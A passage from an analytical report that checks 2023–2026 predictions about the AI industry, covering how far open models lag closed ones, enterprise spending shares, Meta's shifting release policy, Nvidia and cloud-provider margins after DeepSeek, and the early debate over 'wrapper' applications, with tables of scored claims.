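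Sernau was right that catching up would cost less than leading. The same data put the computing used to train Kimi K2.5 at about an eleventh of that used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. The two models' overall scores are close. Developers can save money through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. But someone else has to build the better model first, so distillation is more useful for catching up than for overtaking.

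### How many months behind?

Most researchers express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open ones. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months.

| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, in TIME | Best open models at the time | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average since January 2023 | 3 months |
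| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| May 2026 | CAISI, a US government body | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time | 3.4 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time taken to match the first leading models built for agents | 4.8 to 6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Cybersecurity skills | 6 to 7 months |

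The lag falls from twelve months to three in the first two rows mostly because the method changed. The three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the period for which Epoch AI had earlier found a one-year lag.

The newer method uses an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. They treated an older leader as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

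That is a lenient standard. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has a central score of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, but the two can still count as level because their uncertainty ranges overlap. If the open model must have the higher central score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

The estimated gap depends even more on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind closed models in CAISI's evaluation but only 2.2 months behind in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which compares it with the earliest closed model to get the same score on a different index. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

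It is also unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open models need to match the first closed model of each new era has halved twice. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and about five to match the first strong agents. But closed developers have usually released better models by then. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* averaged 18 measures and found that the lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months, although the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two. The date in its title has passed, and the best open models are still some months behind.

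The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models now trail frontier models in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

The memo's technical forecast is partly right. Open models became serious competitors, but they took years rather than weeks and used the expensive training that Sernau expected them to avoid.

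### What large companies planned, and what they did

In March 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that enterprises expected "a significant shift of usage towards open source" from 2024 onwards. For *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI*, Wang and Xu (2024) surveyed 70 business leaders and interviewed dozens more. They estimated that closed models had 80% to 90% of the market in 2023. But 46% of those surveyed preferred open models, and some companies were aiming for an even split between open and closed models.

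The firm's later surveys found the opposite. In January 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported that the preference for closed models had risen steadily since the first survey. The sample was 100 executives at very large companies. A survey by another investor, covered below, found that three closed developers had 88% of enterprise use in 2025.

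The report was right that some companies were aiming for an even split between open and closed models. It also forecast a significant shift toward open models. A fair test of that forecast is whether their share is clearly above 20%, the most it could have been in 2023. On the available surveys, the forecast is wrong, but those surveys end in January 2026, so they don't cover any gains from the stronger open models of summer 2026.

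The reasons the leaders gave in 2024 help explain what happened. They valued open models mainly for control over their data and for the ability to adapt a model to their own work. Cost ranked lower. Within two years both main reasons had weakened:

- **Control.** In March 2024, about 40% of companies were comfortable using a model hosted directly by its developer. By January 2026 it was about 80%.
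- **Adaptation.** Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, found that better models had made fine-tuning less necessary. Companies could often get similar results by putting their material into the request.

Closed developers also offered cheaper small models, which removed part of open models' remaining cost advantage. DeepSeek's well-publicized open model of January 2025 made little difference to these buyers. By May, 3% of the companies surveyed were using DeepSeek in their products or operations, compared with 23% for OpenAI's o3. DeepSeek use was higher among startups.

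The 2024 survey also found that companies wanted to use several models, and they went on to do so. By January 2026, 81% were using or testing at least three model families, though they mostly chose closed ones.

### Who gets the spending

Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, publishes the most detailed estimate of what American companies spend on models. Its annual report on business use of AI, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put Anthropic's share of that spending at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. The remaining 12% covers Meta's Llama, Mistral, Cohere and many smaller developers, some of which also sell closed models. Open models therefore probably had less than 12%, unless respondents counted open models from OpenAI and Google under their makers' names.

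These shares are estimates of spending on direct model access. About 500 decision-makers took part in the research, and respondents reported how much of their work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's use and checked them against public financial figures. It estimated the whole market for direct access at $12.5 billion in 2025, so 12% would be $1.5 billion.

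The market total leaves out what companies pay firms such as Amazon and Fireworks to run models for them. This matters for open models because the models are free and customers pay for the hosting. A company that moved from Claude to an open model on rented servers could disappear from the total while still spending on AI.

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, found that OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Each investor's survey ranked a company in its own portfolio first. Both results could be honest, because Menlo included startups in its sample and Andreessen Horowitz did not. But the ranking of closed developers is less certain than it appears in either report. The two firms agree that closed models lead, and Menlo Ventures (2025) had already reported in the middle of the year that spending was consolidating around a few of them.

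### Large use, small revenue

Open models look much stronger when measured by tokens than by revenue. In the Mozilla figures cited earlier, they had about a third of use and 4% of revenue. In this invented example, a difference in price is enough to produce both numbers.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Revenue | Share of use | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 100 million | $0.50 | $50 | 33% | 4% |
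| Closed models | 200 million | $6.00 | $1,200 | 67% | 96% |

If companies run another 100 million tokens through open models on their own machines, open models' share of use rises to 50%, but their share of revenue stays at 4% because nobody sells those tokens. The $50 spent on open models goes first to the hosting company, and the model's developer may receive none of it.

The example also shows why "taking the market" can be misleading. If every customer switched to open models, those models would have 100% of revenue, but total revenue would fall from $1,250 to $150 and customers would save the other $1,100.

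Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, fits this pattern. In mid-2026, gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, processed 36% as many tokens there as Anthropic's much newer Opus 4.8. Many users evidently had work for which a cheap, year-old model was good enough. But OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market. It attracts programmers who like to compare models, and its counts leave out direct contracts with developers and models that companies run themselves.

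Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI was selling through direct access at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume may have grown since. If Fireworks charged an average of 20 cents per million tokens, a price assumed here for illustration, it would take in about $2.9 billion a year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was above $65 billion at the time of the report.

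This is strong evidence against the memo's commercial forecast. OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue in 2025, so people did pay. Sernau thought in 2023 that the best small models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT," and so was predicting trouble for the paid models of that time. This weakens the defense that the forecast depended on free models matching the best paid ones, which they never quite did.

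Test scores may also be the wrong thing to compare. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis team's own combined measure, yet the team still preferred Fable for daily work. It explained that Anthropic had built better products around its model and that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

### Meta's change of course

For a while, Meta seemed to be proving the memo right. By mid-2024, Llama had mostly caught up with closed models in speed and accuracy, according to Fortune (2024). Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter published with Llama 3.1 that July that he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry, starting the next year.

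No Llama model led the industry in 2025, so the forecast was wrong. Llama 4 came out that spring and disappointed. Cloutier and colleagues say it ended the momentum DeepSeek had given open models, while Google and OpenAI moved further ahead.

Meta then kept its next leading model closed, releasing Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own products and a paid service. The model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, above any open model but below the 157.7 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro from a month earlier.

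In August Meta partly reversed course again. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reported that the company had released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the most advanced model it had on the market. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that American open models needed to compete with Chinese ones. Nolan suggested that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

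Meta can switch between open and closed releases because it earns its money from advertising. It loses few sales by giving a model away, and doing so may hurt competitors that depend on selling theirs. But Meta can also keep a model closed whenever it has one worth selling, which is a risk for companies that build on its open releases.

The memo's claim that Meta was the clear winner is wrong by every obvious measure. Nolan credits Llama with giving Meta influence among developers, while competitors earned more by selling access to their models. By 2026 Meta no longer led even among open models, the strongest of which came from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

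### Do open models limit what closed ones can charge?

An open model can lower a closed model's price without winning any customers, because buyers will pay extra for a better product only up to what its advantage is worth to them. Suppose hosting companies sell open models for $1 per million tokens, and a new open model reduces the value of a closed model's advantage from $5 to $2. The most the closed developer can charge then falls from $6 to $3. If it cuts its price from $6 to $2.90, it keeps the customer, so the price falls by more than half while the open model's market share stays at zero.

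There is some evidence that cheaper closed models can compete with open ones on price. By January 2026, technology executives had told Andreessen Horowitz that the total costs of using open and closed models were converging because developers and cloud companies had cut prices. That July, OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80%, which kept it competitive with DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

The evidence can't show how much of the decline in prices open models caused, because running models was getting cheaper and closed developers were also competing with one another. In the 2025 survey, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cost 26 cents per million tokens and a comparable OpenAI model cost 70 cents, so a buyer could get a lower price without switching to an open model.

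Open models seem to have only loosely limited what companies could charge for the best closed models. Anthropic's estimated margin on inference rose in early 2026, when open models were about four months behind. Customers with difficult work were apparently willing to pay a lot more for a model that was four months ahead.

A short lag could still hurt closed developers by giving them less time to recover their costs. If customers left as soon as an open model caught up, the developer of the $5 billion model in the previous section's example would recover $2 billion with a four-month lag and $3 billion with a six-month lag. In practice, many customers stay longer. The 2025 survey found that switching was getting harder as companies built long, multi-step tasks around a particular model.

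Comparing a closed developer's margins on work that open models do well with its margins on other work would give better evidence. If margins fell mainly on the former after strong open models were released, those models would be the likely cause. Developers don't publish margins in that much detail, so it is plausible that open models limit what closed developers can charge for routine work, but unproven that they do so for the most demanding work.

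### Scored claims

The table includes some claims about ability, which the scoring rules normally exclude, because the commercial arguments depended on them. Hassabis gets credit for rejecting a fashionable argument, and Google's share of enterprise spending rose from 7% in 2023 to 21% in 2025, according to Menlo's figures. Sernau's prediction about OpenAI remains unresolved because it uses the word "eventually" instead of a date.

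| Who | Date | Claim | Test | Verdict | Kind of reasoning | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Sernau | April 2023 | Cheap updates to small open models are quickly closing the gap with closed ones | Open models are less than a year behind by December 2026, and got there this way | Partly right | Technical convergence | Google employee |
| Luke Sernau | April 2023 | People won't pay for restricted models when free ones are comparable | Closed models bring in little revenue by December 2026 | Wrong | Technical convergence | Google employee |
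| Luke Sernau | April 2023 | Open alternatives will eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changes its policy | Open models overtake OpenAI's in ability and use | Still open | Technical convergence | Google employee |
| Luke Sernau | April 2023 | Meta is the clear winner from open models | Meta leads in ability, model revenue or open models in December 2026 | Wrong | Historical analogy | Google employee |
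| Demis Hassabis | July 2023 | Google's researchers will bring it to the front of the field, despite open models | Google is among the leading developers and has gained paying customers by December 2026 | Right | Scarce input | Head of Google DeepMind |
| Wang and Xu | March 2024 | Large companies will shift significantly towards open models | Open models have clearly more than 20% of enterprise use by December 2026 | Wrong, on surveys up to January 2026 | Trend extrapolation | Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, including OpenAI |
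| Mark Zuckerberg | July 2024 | Llama models will become the most advanced in the industry, starting in 2025 | A Llama model is the most capable available at some point in 2025 | Wrong | Trend extrapolation | Chief executive and major shareholder of Meta |

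## Did chip makers and cloud providers keep their profits?

Chip makers and cloud providers kept their profits through October 2026. Nvidia still kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs, and Amazon's cloud business kept 35% of its 2025 revenue as operating profit, up from 27% in 2023. Most forecasts that efficient models or new competitors would have ended these profits by that date look wrong. The next few quarters may be harder, because Nvidia expects its margin to fall and has committed to buying far more supplies than it currently uses.

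### What Andreessen Horowitz wrote in 2023

In *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, published seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023) of Andreessen Horowitz asked which part of the industry would keep the money. They had spent a year meeting founders. They divided the industry into applications, models and infrastructure, which combined cloud providers and chip makers.

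They mainly observed that infrastructure companies were the biggest winners so far. They singled out Nvidia, whose data center sales were $3.8 billion in the quarter to October 2022. Nvidia had invested in its chips for decades, and it had a large body of software written for them and a strong position in universities. Research papers cited its processors 90 times as often as those of the leading AI chip start-ups combined. The observation described the market at the time, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast, but it held up. Nvidia's quarterly data center sales were 28 times as high four years later.

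The essay also estimated that cloud companies received 10% to 20% of generative AI revenue. Application companies spent about 20% to 40% of their revenue on running and adapting models. When they paid a model developer, the developer passed about half of that on to a cloud company. The estimate was probably low, because an application company that rented computers directly would have paid the full 20% to 40% to a cloud company. Exponential View later put the share for hosting at 30%.

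Venture capital explains how infrastructure could capture most of the money in the industry, as the essay states, despite a share of 10% to 20%. Start-ups that trained their own models spent up to 80% or 90% of their early funding on cloud computing, so infrastructure companies took in much more than customers' payments could have supported. Slok's 2026 warning about chip makers' profits is based on the same dependence on investors.

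The authors made only two clear predictions about infrastructure. They were "strong believers" that specialized clouds would take market share from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and they expected "many, many players" and healthy competition at every level. The second is partly right. Several companies compete seriously in models and in cloud computing, but Nvidia's 75% gross margin is hard to reconcile with healthy competition in chips.

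The rest of the essay is hedged. It called infrastructure "seemingly defensible," but also said that no layer appeared to have a systemic moat, since cloud companies rented out the same chips and chip companies used the same factories. It described ordinary advantages such as scale and distribution as rarely lasting, and said it wasn't clear whether anyone would win the whole market. This part is too vague to score, because an investor could have cited it as a reason to buy Nvidia's shares or to sell them. In May 2024, *Open Models and Maturation* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and Harris, 2024) still described the market as very fluid.

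### How the large clouds kept their customers

Bornstein and his co-authors worried that customers could easily move AI work between clouds. Running a model requires little stored data beyond the model itself, and an Nvidia chip is the same wherever a customer rents it. Under Bertrand's assumptions, cloud companies should then cut prices until their profits disappear.

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, went further in *Amazon's Cloud Crisis* (March 2023) and predicted that Amazon Web Services (AWS) would "lose the future of computing." He gave no date, so the default deadline of December 2026 applies, and a lenient test is whether AWS's profits are lower by then. They grew by 85% between 2023 and 2025, so the forecast is wrong. SemiAnalysis now reports that AWS has built data centers much faster than its peers and is getting good results from Trainium, its own AI chip.

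In November 2023, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023) argued that AI showed no sign of becoming a winner-take-all market, partly because every major cloud company already had AI products. That was right. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists five cloud companies already running Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin: Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. A forecast of no change would also have been right, since several large companies already shared the cloud market in 2023. SiliconANGLE added that Oracle and IBM had "spoiler potential," a claim that no outcome could disprove.

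CoreWeave and Nebius are specialized clouds, which mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia's sales give an idea of how fast such companies have grown. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $47.5 billion of data center products to specialized AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, up 195% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. The published growth rates imply that sales to the largest cloud and internet companies rose by about 71%, and that their share of Nvidia's data center sales fell from 69% to 56%.

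The prediction that specialized clouds would gain share is therefore right for AI computing. It was easy to fulfill, because they had very little of the market in January 2023. Nvidia's customer group also includes many companies that aren't clouds.

It is less clear whether they have made money. CoreWeave's revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, according to the prospectus for its 2025 share offering. In 2024 it earned an operating profit of $324 million, but interest on about $8 billion of debt exceeded that, and it had a net loss of $863 million. Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue, which means one of the big three had passed on much of the work CoreWeave won. These early accounts come from a period of rapid expansion, so they can't show what the company would earn in a mature market. The essay predicted a gain in market share but did not cover profit.

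The large cloud providers kept customers mostly through services other than chips. Creative Strategies' *The AI Cloud Stack* cites their security, data platforms, compliance work and purchasing relationships, which took years to build and which Teece would call complementary assets. It describes specialized clouds as unlikely to become full rivals soon.

According to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), Microsoft built Fireworks' software for running open models into its own cloud service in March 2026 because it was better than Microsoft's. Fireworks does the technical work, but Microsoft keeps the customer's account, the billing and the controls over data. Activant thinks Fireworks gained quick access to customers by giving up the relationships that would have protected it later.

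### DeepSeek and the $600 billion fall

The Chinese company DeepSeek raised doubts about chip makers' prospects with two models. It released its V3 language model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Hansen and Alpert (2025) reported in *AI Stock Rout* that DeepSeek said R1 could do advanced work without the most advanced chips. If that was true, American companies might not need as much Nvidia hardware as they were ordering.

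*The DeepSeek effect* presents $5.6 million, the figure that alarmed investors, as the cost of training a frontier model. DeepSeek calculated this figure in its technical report by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covered only V3's final training run and left out the cost of earlier research, failed experiments, staff and buying the chips. It was therefore a fair measure of that run's efficiency but a poor estimate of what another company would have to spend to develop a comparable model.

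Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% on 27 January 2025, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, according to Kahn (2025). That was about seven times its operating profit for the financial year ending that month. Nvidia had announced no drop in orders, so the fall reflected a change in what investors expected.

Some of them may have read Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn who had worked in finance. On 24 January he published "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock," a 12,000-word argument for selling the shares short, or betting that they will fall. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, he saw only 35 readers the next day. Then the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared the post with their millions of followers. Bankless' *DeepSeek R1 & The Short Case For Nvidia Stock* (2025), an interview with Emanuel, also links the post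 to the crash. But DeepSeek's models were all over the news that weekend, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall he caused.

Emanuel's recommendation to short Nvidia is too vague to score because it didn't specify a holding period. The short made money on the next trading day, but Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion at the time and later passed $5 trillion, so anyone who held the position until then lost heavily. Emanuel himself profited from the recommendation because hedge funds paid him $1,000 an hour for telephone calls that week, according to *The blogger who helped spark Nvidia’s $600 billion stock collapse* (2025).

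Slope of Hope's *Betting Against Nvidia Again*, a trading blog post from January 2025, relied on the physicist Steve Hsu's argument that demand for Nvidia's chips would decline. It predicted that if Hsu was right, the decline would clearly show in Nvidia's sales forecast by its August 2025 earnings call. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter after that call was $57.0 billion, up from an average of $32.6 billion a quarter in the year before the bet. The prediction was wrong, but the writer deserves credit for naming a date, which made it easier to check.

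Nvidia's biggest customers didn't cut back either. In the first quarter of 2025, which included the crash, the three large American cloud businesses grew 26% from a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). theCUBE Research put their capital spending for that quarter at about $63 billion.

### How greater efficiency can increase demand

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Analysts applied the same idea to DeepSeek within days. BusinessDay reported that C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald expected more demand for computing, and that Sandeep Deshpande of JP Morgan thought cheaper AI might spread faster and raise demand for Nvidia's chips.

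This depends on price elasticity, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. Suppose better software lets each chip answer ten times as many requests, and competition cuts the price of a request to a tenth of what it was. Serving the old number of requests would take 10 chips instead of 100. The table shows how many chips would be needed once customers respond to the lower price, if elasticity stays constant.

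| Price elasticity | Increase in requests | Chips needed (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 316 |

When AI gets cheaper, demand for chips grows only if the elasticity of demand for AI is above 1, meaning that use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Below 1, demand for chips shrinks, as the pessimists predicted. In January 2025 nobody knew this elasticity, so both forecasts were plausible and neither followed from DeepSeek's efficiency alone.

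So far the optimists look right. Nvidia's revenue grew by 65% in the financial year after the crash, and its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. Muse's forecast had no deadline, and the default deadline is still about seven weeks away, so the forecast formally remains open. For demand to return to where it was, Nvidia's revenue would have to fall by about two-thirds from its October level. Deshpande, as BusinessDay reported, said only that cheaper AI "may" have this effect, so he did not commit to a prediction.

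The sales figures support the forecast better than the reason given for it. Models also became much more capable in those two years, investors provided enormous sums, and agents began to use far more computing for each task. Any of these could have raised chip sales even if elasticity was below 1. A forecaster who extended Nvidia's recent growth, without using Jevons's argument, would also have been right.

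The effect also concerns how much is sold, but profit depends on price too. If efficiency doubles the demand for chips but three new suppliers push prices down, Nvidia could sell more chips and still earn less.

### Rival chips and customers' own designs

Emanuel also argued that competition would make Nvidia's margins hard to sustain. He pointed to start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, chips designed by Nvidia's own customers, and easier programming tools. Nvidia later licensed Groq's technology, which gave it a competitor's designs and made money for Groq's investors, including Palihapitiya, who had helped spread Emanuel's post.

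Air Street Capital made the opposite forecast in 2024, correctly predicting that challengers would not meaningfully weaken Nvidia's position within a year. Nvidia's gross margin over the longer period also fits this forecast. The company reported 73.4% for the quarter to October 2025, slightly less than a year later.

Large cloud companies are more dangerous competitors than start-ups because they can use their own chips without finding customers for them. The Next Platform (2026), which covers data center hardware, stresses that designing a chip pays only at high volume. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia charges $40,000 for a chip, and a customer could design an equivalent for $1 billion and make each one for $15,000. The customer would save $25,000 a chip and break even at 40,000 chips. A start-up that needed only 5,000 would pay $215,000 for each, including the design cost.

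Google has done this with its tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon with Trainium. Neither publishes how much of its AI work runs on its own chips, and market shares based on sales understate the importance of these chips. Suppose a cloud company in the example uses 500,000 of its own chips, which cost $8.5 billion including the design, and 500,000 from Nvidia, which cost $20 billion. Nvidia's chips would account for 70% of the spending but half of the work.

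Counting the companies that use Nvidia has the opposite problem. *The real winners of the AI Race*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, found that 11 of 12 leading generative AI start-ups used Nvidia's chips, but a company that runs most of its work on TPUs and a little on Nvidia's hardware would still count as a user.

Nvidia's sales to the very large cloud and internet companies, several of which design chips, grew much more slowly than its sales to everyone else. This may be a sign that those companies were moving work to their own hardware, but it could also be because smaller clouds were growing quickly from a low base, and the figures can't separate the two. In either case, a 71% rise in a year isn't an erosion of Nvidia's business. During a shortage, a cloud company can use every chip it designs and still buy every one Nvidia will sell it.

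Software may be a more important barrier than hardware. Programmers get the best performance from a chip by writing kernels, small programs that control how it performs a particular operation. Rewriting these for each new type of chip is difficult and expensive. Most existing kernels are for Nvidia's chips, so a customer who switches loses much of that work.

Activant describes how Nvidia defends this advantage. On the H100 chip, an independently written kernel for one central operation reached 60% of the chip's theoretical top speed, while Nvidia's own version reached 32%. On the next generation, an independent kernel reached 72% and Nvidia's reached 55%, but Nvidia then adopted the same techniques and closed the gap. Outsiders' improvements therefore make Nvidia's chips more attractive.

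AI could weaken this barrier by writing the kernels itself. A start-up called Wafer used AI agents to tune software for a chip from AMD, Nvidia's main conventional rival, and reached first place in a speed ranking for AMD hardware. Such work would previously have taken engineers weeks. Tri Dao, who wrote some of the best-known kernels, thinks automatic kernel writing is at a very early stage because good training examples are scarce, but he expects a solution within one or two years. Activant treats automatic kernel writing mainly as a threat to companies like Fireworks. It would also make leaving Nvidia cheaper, so the competition argument is stronger for 2028 than it was for 2025.

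### Memory becomes expensive

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, though perhaps for a reason its critics didn't foresee. Blackwood lists memory costs and the growing complexity of Nvidia's systems among investors' new concerns. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the following financial year.

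Nvidia's margin can fall like this even if competitors take none of its profit. Suppose it sells a system for $100 that costs $25 to make, a margin of 75%. If memory then costs $10 more and Nvidia raises its price by the same $10, the margin drops to 68%, but Nvidia still earns $75 and the customer's extra $10 goes to the memory maker.

Nvidia's forecast suggests that its weekly gross profit will stay about the same. The company expects $130 billion of revenue in a quarter with 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. At the middle of its margin range, that is $6.6 billion of gross profit a week, compared with $6.7 billion in the previous quarter. One weak forecast doesn't establish a trend, because companies often issue forecasts they expect to beat, and early production of a new system such as Vera Rubin can be costly. If the margin stays near 71% after production settles, suppliers will have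 captured part of the profit Nvidia used to keep.

Rented computing was also expensive in 2026, as Anthropic's short-term contracts showed. The 2023 essay included a cloud company's report that the list price of Nvidia's A100 chip had risen since its launch, and it raised the question of what would happen to cloud providers and Nvidia when the shortage ended. Nearly four years later, buyers are still paying extra for scarce computing, so that question can't be answered yet.

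None of the forecasts scored below named memory as the next shortage. The closest reasoning came from people who looked for bottlenecks elsewhere. SemiAnalysis says that in December 2025 it was the first to report a growing shortage of CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips. In May 2025, theCUBE Research argued that electricity was the constraint on the large clouds' growth, and predicted that the winners would be companies that secured energy, managed their chips well and turned both into profitable services. The last condition makes the prediction circular, since a company with profitable services has by definition made money.

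These examples suggest that profits tended to be high where an input was scarce, but that few people could tell which input would become scarce next. Even Palihapitiya, in his 2026 letter on bottlenecks, treated one memory shortage as already solved.

### What a fall in demand could reverse

Nvidia has prepared for more growth by increasing its commitments to suppliers, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest results. The new total is more than 13 times its direct costs for the quarter, but Nvidia expects to use these supplies faster than that ratio implies because it forecasts 75% revenue growth for the financial year ending in January 2028 (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If orders fell instead, the contracts that secured scarce parts during the boom could leave Nvidia paying for components it didn't need, which would reduce its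 profit.

Nvidia also supports some of its customers financially. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for customers after subtracting the supply contracts. Nvidia planned $250 billion of support for an OpenAI data center project in Ohio, then reduced the plan to $120 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026). If customers fail, a supplier that helps them pay loses both future sales and the money it put at risk.

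Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, sees Nvidia as the symbol of an overbuilt industry. According to Quartz, he thinks its share price depends on cloud and internet companies spending nearly $3 trillion on chips and data centers. Nvidia replied that its investments in customers were a tiny part of its revenue and that those customers earned most of their money from others. That reply is less reassuring now that its commitments to customers exceed one quarter's sales. Burry could be right about overbuilding even though Nvidia's profits have been real, since a supplier can earn a great deal from customers who buy too much.

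A slump in 2027 could change only some of the verdicts. Muse's forecast could still fail, and specialized clouds with large debts could lose the market share they have gained. But the deadlines for Patel's forecast about Amazon and the Slope of Hope bet have passed, so both would remain wrong even if AWS or Nvidia collapsed.

### Scored claims

| Who | Date | Claim | Test | Verdict | Kind of reasoning | Financial stake |
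|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornstein and colleagues | January 2023 | Specialized clouds will take market share from the big three | Their share of AI computing is higher in December 2026 | Right | Economic theory | Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies |
| Bornstein and colleagues | January 2023 | There will be many companies and healthy competition at every level | Several serious competitors in each layer, without one company earning exceptional margins, by December 2026 | Partly right: true of models and clouds, not of chips | Technical convergence | Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies |
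| Dylan Patel | March 2023 | AWS will lose the future of computing | AWS's profits shrink by December 2026 | Wrong | Economic theory | SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and clouds |
| SiliconANGLE | November 2023 | AI won't be a winner-take-all market for cloud companies | Several clouds have substantial AI businesses in December 2026 | Right | Economic theory | None identified |
| Jeffrey Emanuel | January 2025 | Investors have good reason to sell Nvidia's shares short | The shares fall over the holding period | Too vague: right the next trading day, wrong later | Economic theory | Hedge funds paid for his advice afterwards |
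| Slope of Hope, citing Steve Hsu | January 2025 | Falling demand for Nvidia's chips will reach its sales forecast by August 2025 | Nvidia's sales outlook weakens by that date | Wrong | Economic theory | Planned a bet on a fall in the shares |
| C.J. Muse | January 2025 | DeepSeek's efficiency will increase demand for computing | Demand for AI chips stays above its January 2025 level | Still open, but right so far | Economic theory | Works for Cantor Fitzgerald, which trades shares |
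| theCUBE Research | May 2025 | Clouds that secure power and chips and build profitable services will win | None, because the claim assumes the profits it predicts | Too vague | Scarce input | Sells research to technology companies |

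## Did companies building on other firms' models survive?

Some application companies grew faster than almost any earlier software business, but their profits are not yet secure. The best-documented case is Cursor, a coding tool that for months spent more on serving its customers than it collected from them. It kept growing, and SpaceX, which develops its own models, bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. Established software companies' revenue has held up better than their share prices.

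### The wrapper argument

A "wrapper" is an application that adds little to another firm's model. It takes a customer's request, attaches some instructions, sends both to the model and displays the answer. Critics expected companies that sold wrappers to fail, either because rivals could buy access to the same model and copy the product, or because the model's developer could add the same feature to its own product.

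Investors in applications reply that the model is only one part of what customers buy. A law firm that has connected an application to its documents and trained its staff to use it won't leave over a small difference in price. An application company can also send each request to whichever model is best or cheapest. If several developers offer similar models, they have to compete for the company's business, and it keeps more of what its customers pay.

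The first argument is strongest when the application is simple and the model developer wants the same customers. The second holds only if customers are slow to leave and the application can do without its supplier.

### Sequoia's essays and its own corrections

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published the essay *Generative AI* in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. The essay compared the first generative applications to early iPhone apps, which were "somewhat gimmicky and thin," but expected much better ones to follow. It predicted that the best companies would gain a lasting advantage from a "flywheel" in which users produce data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users.

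The essay added that the best companies would be durable and might become massive. This prediction is too vague to score, because survival is also the evidence that a company was one of the best.

A year later, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act Two* listed what the firm had got wrong. Sequoia no longer expected data to protect most applications, since the next generation of general models might wipe out a start-up's data advantage. Customers' working habits and networks of users seemed to be longer-lasting advantages. Established companies such as Google and Adobe had also responded faster than Sequoia expected.

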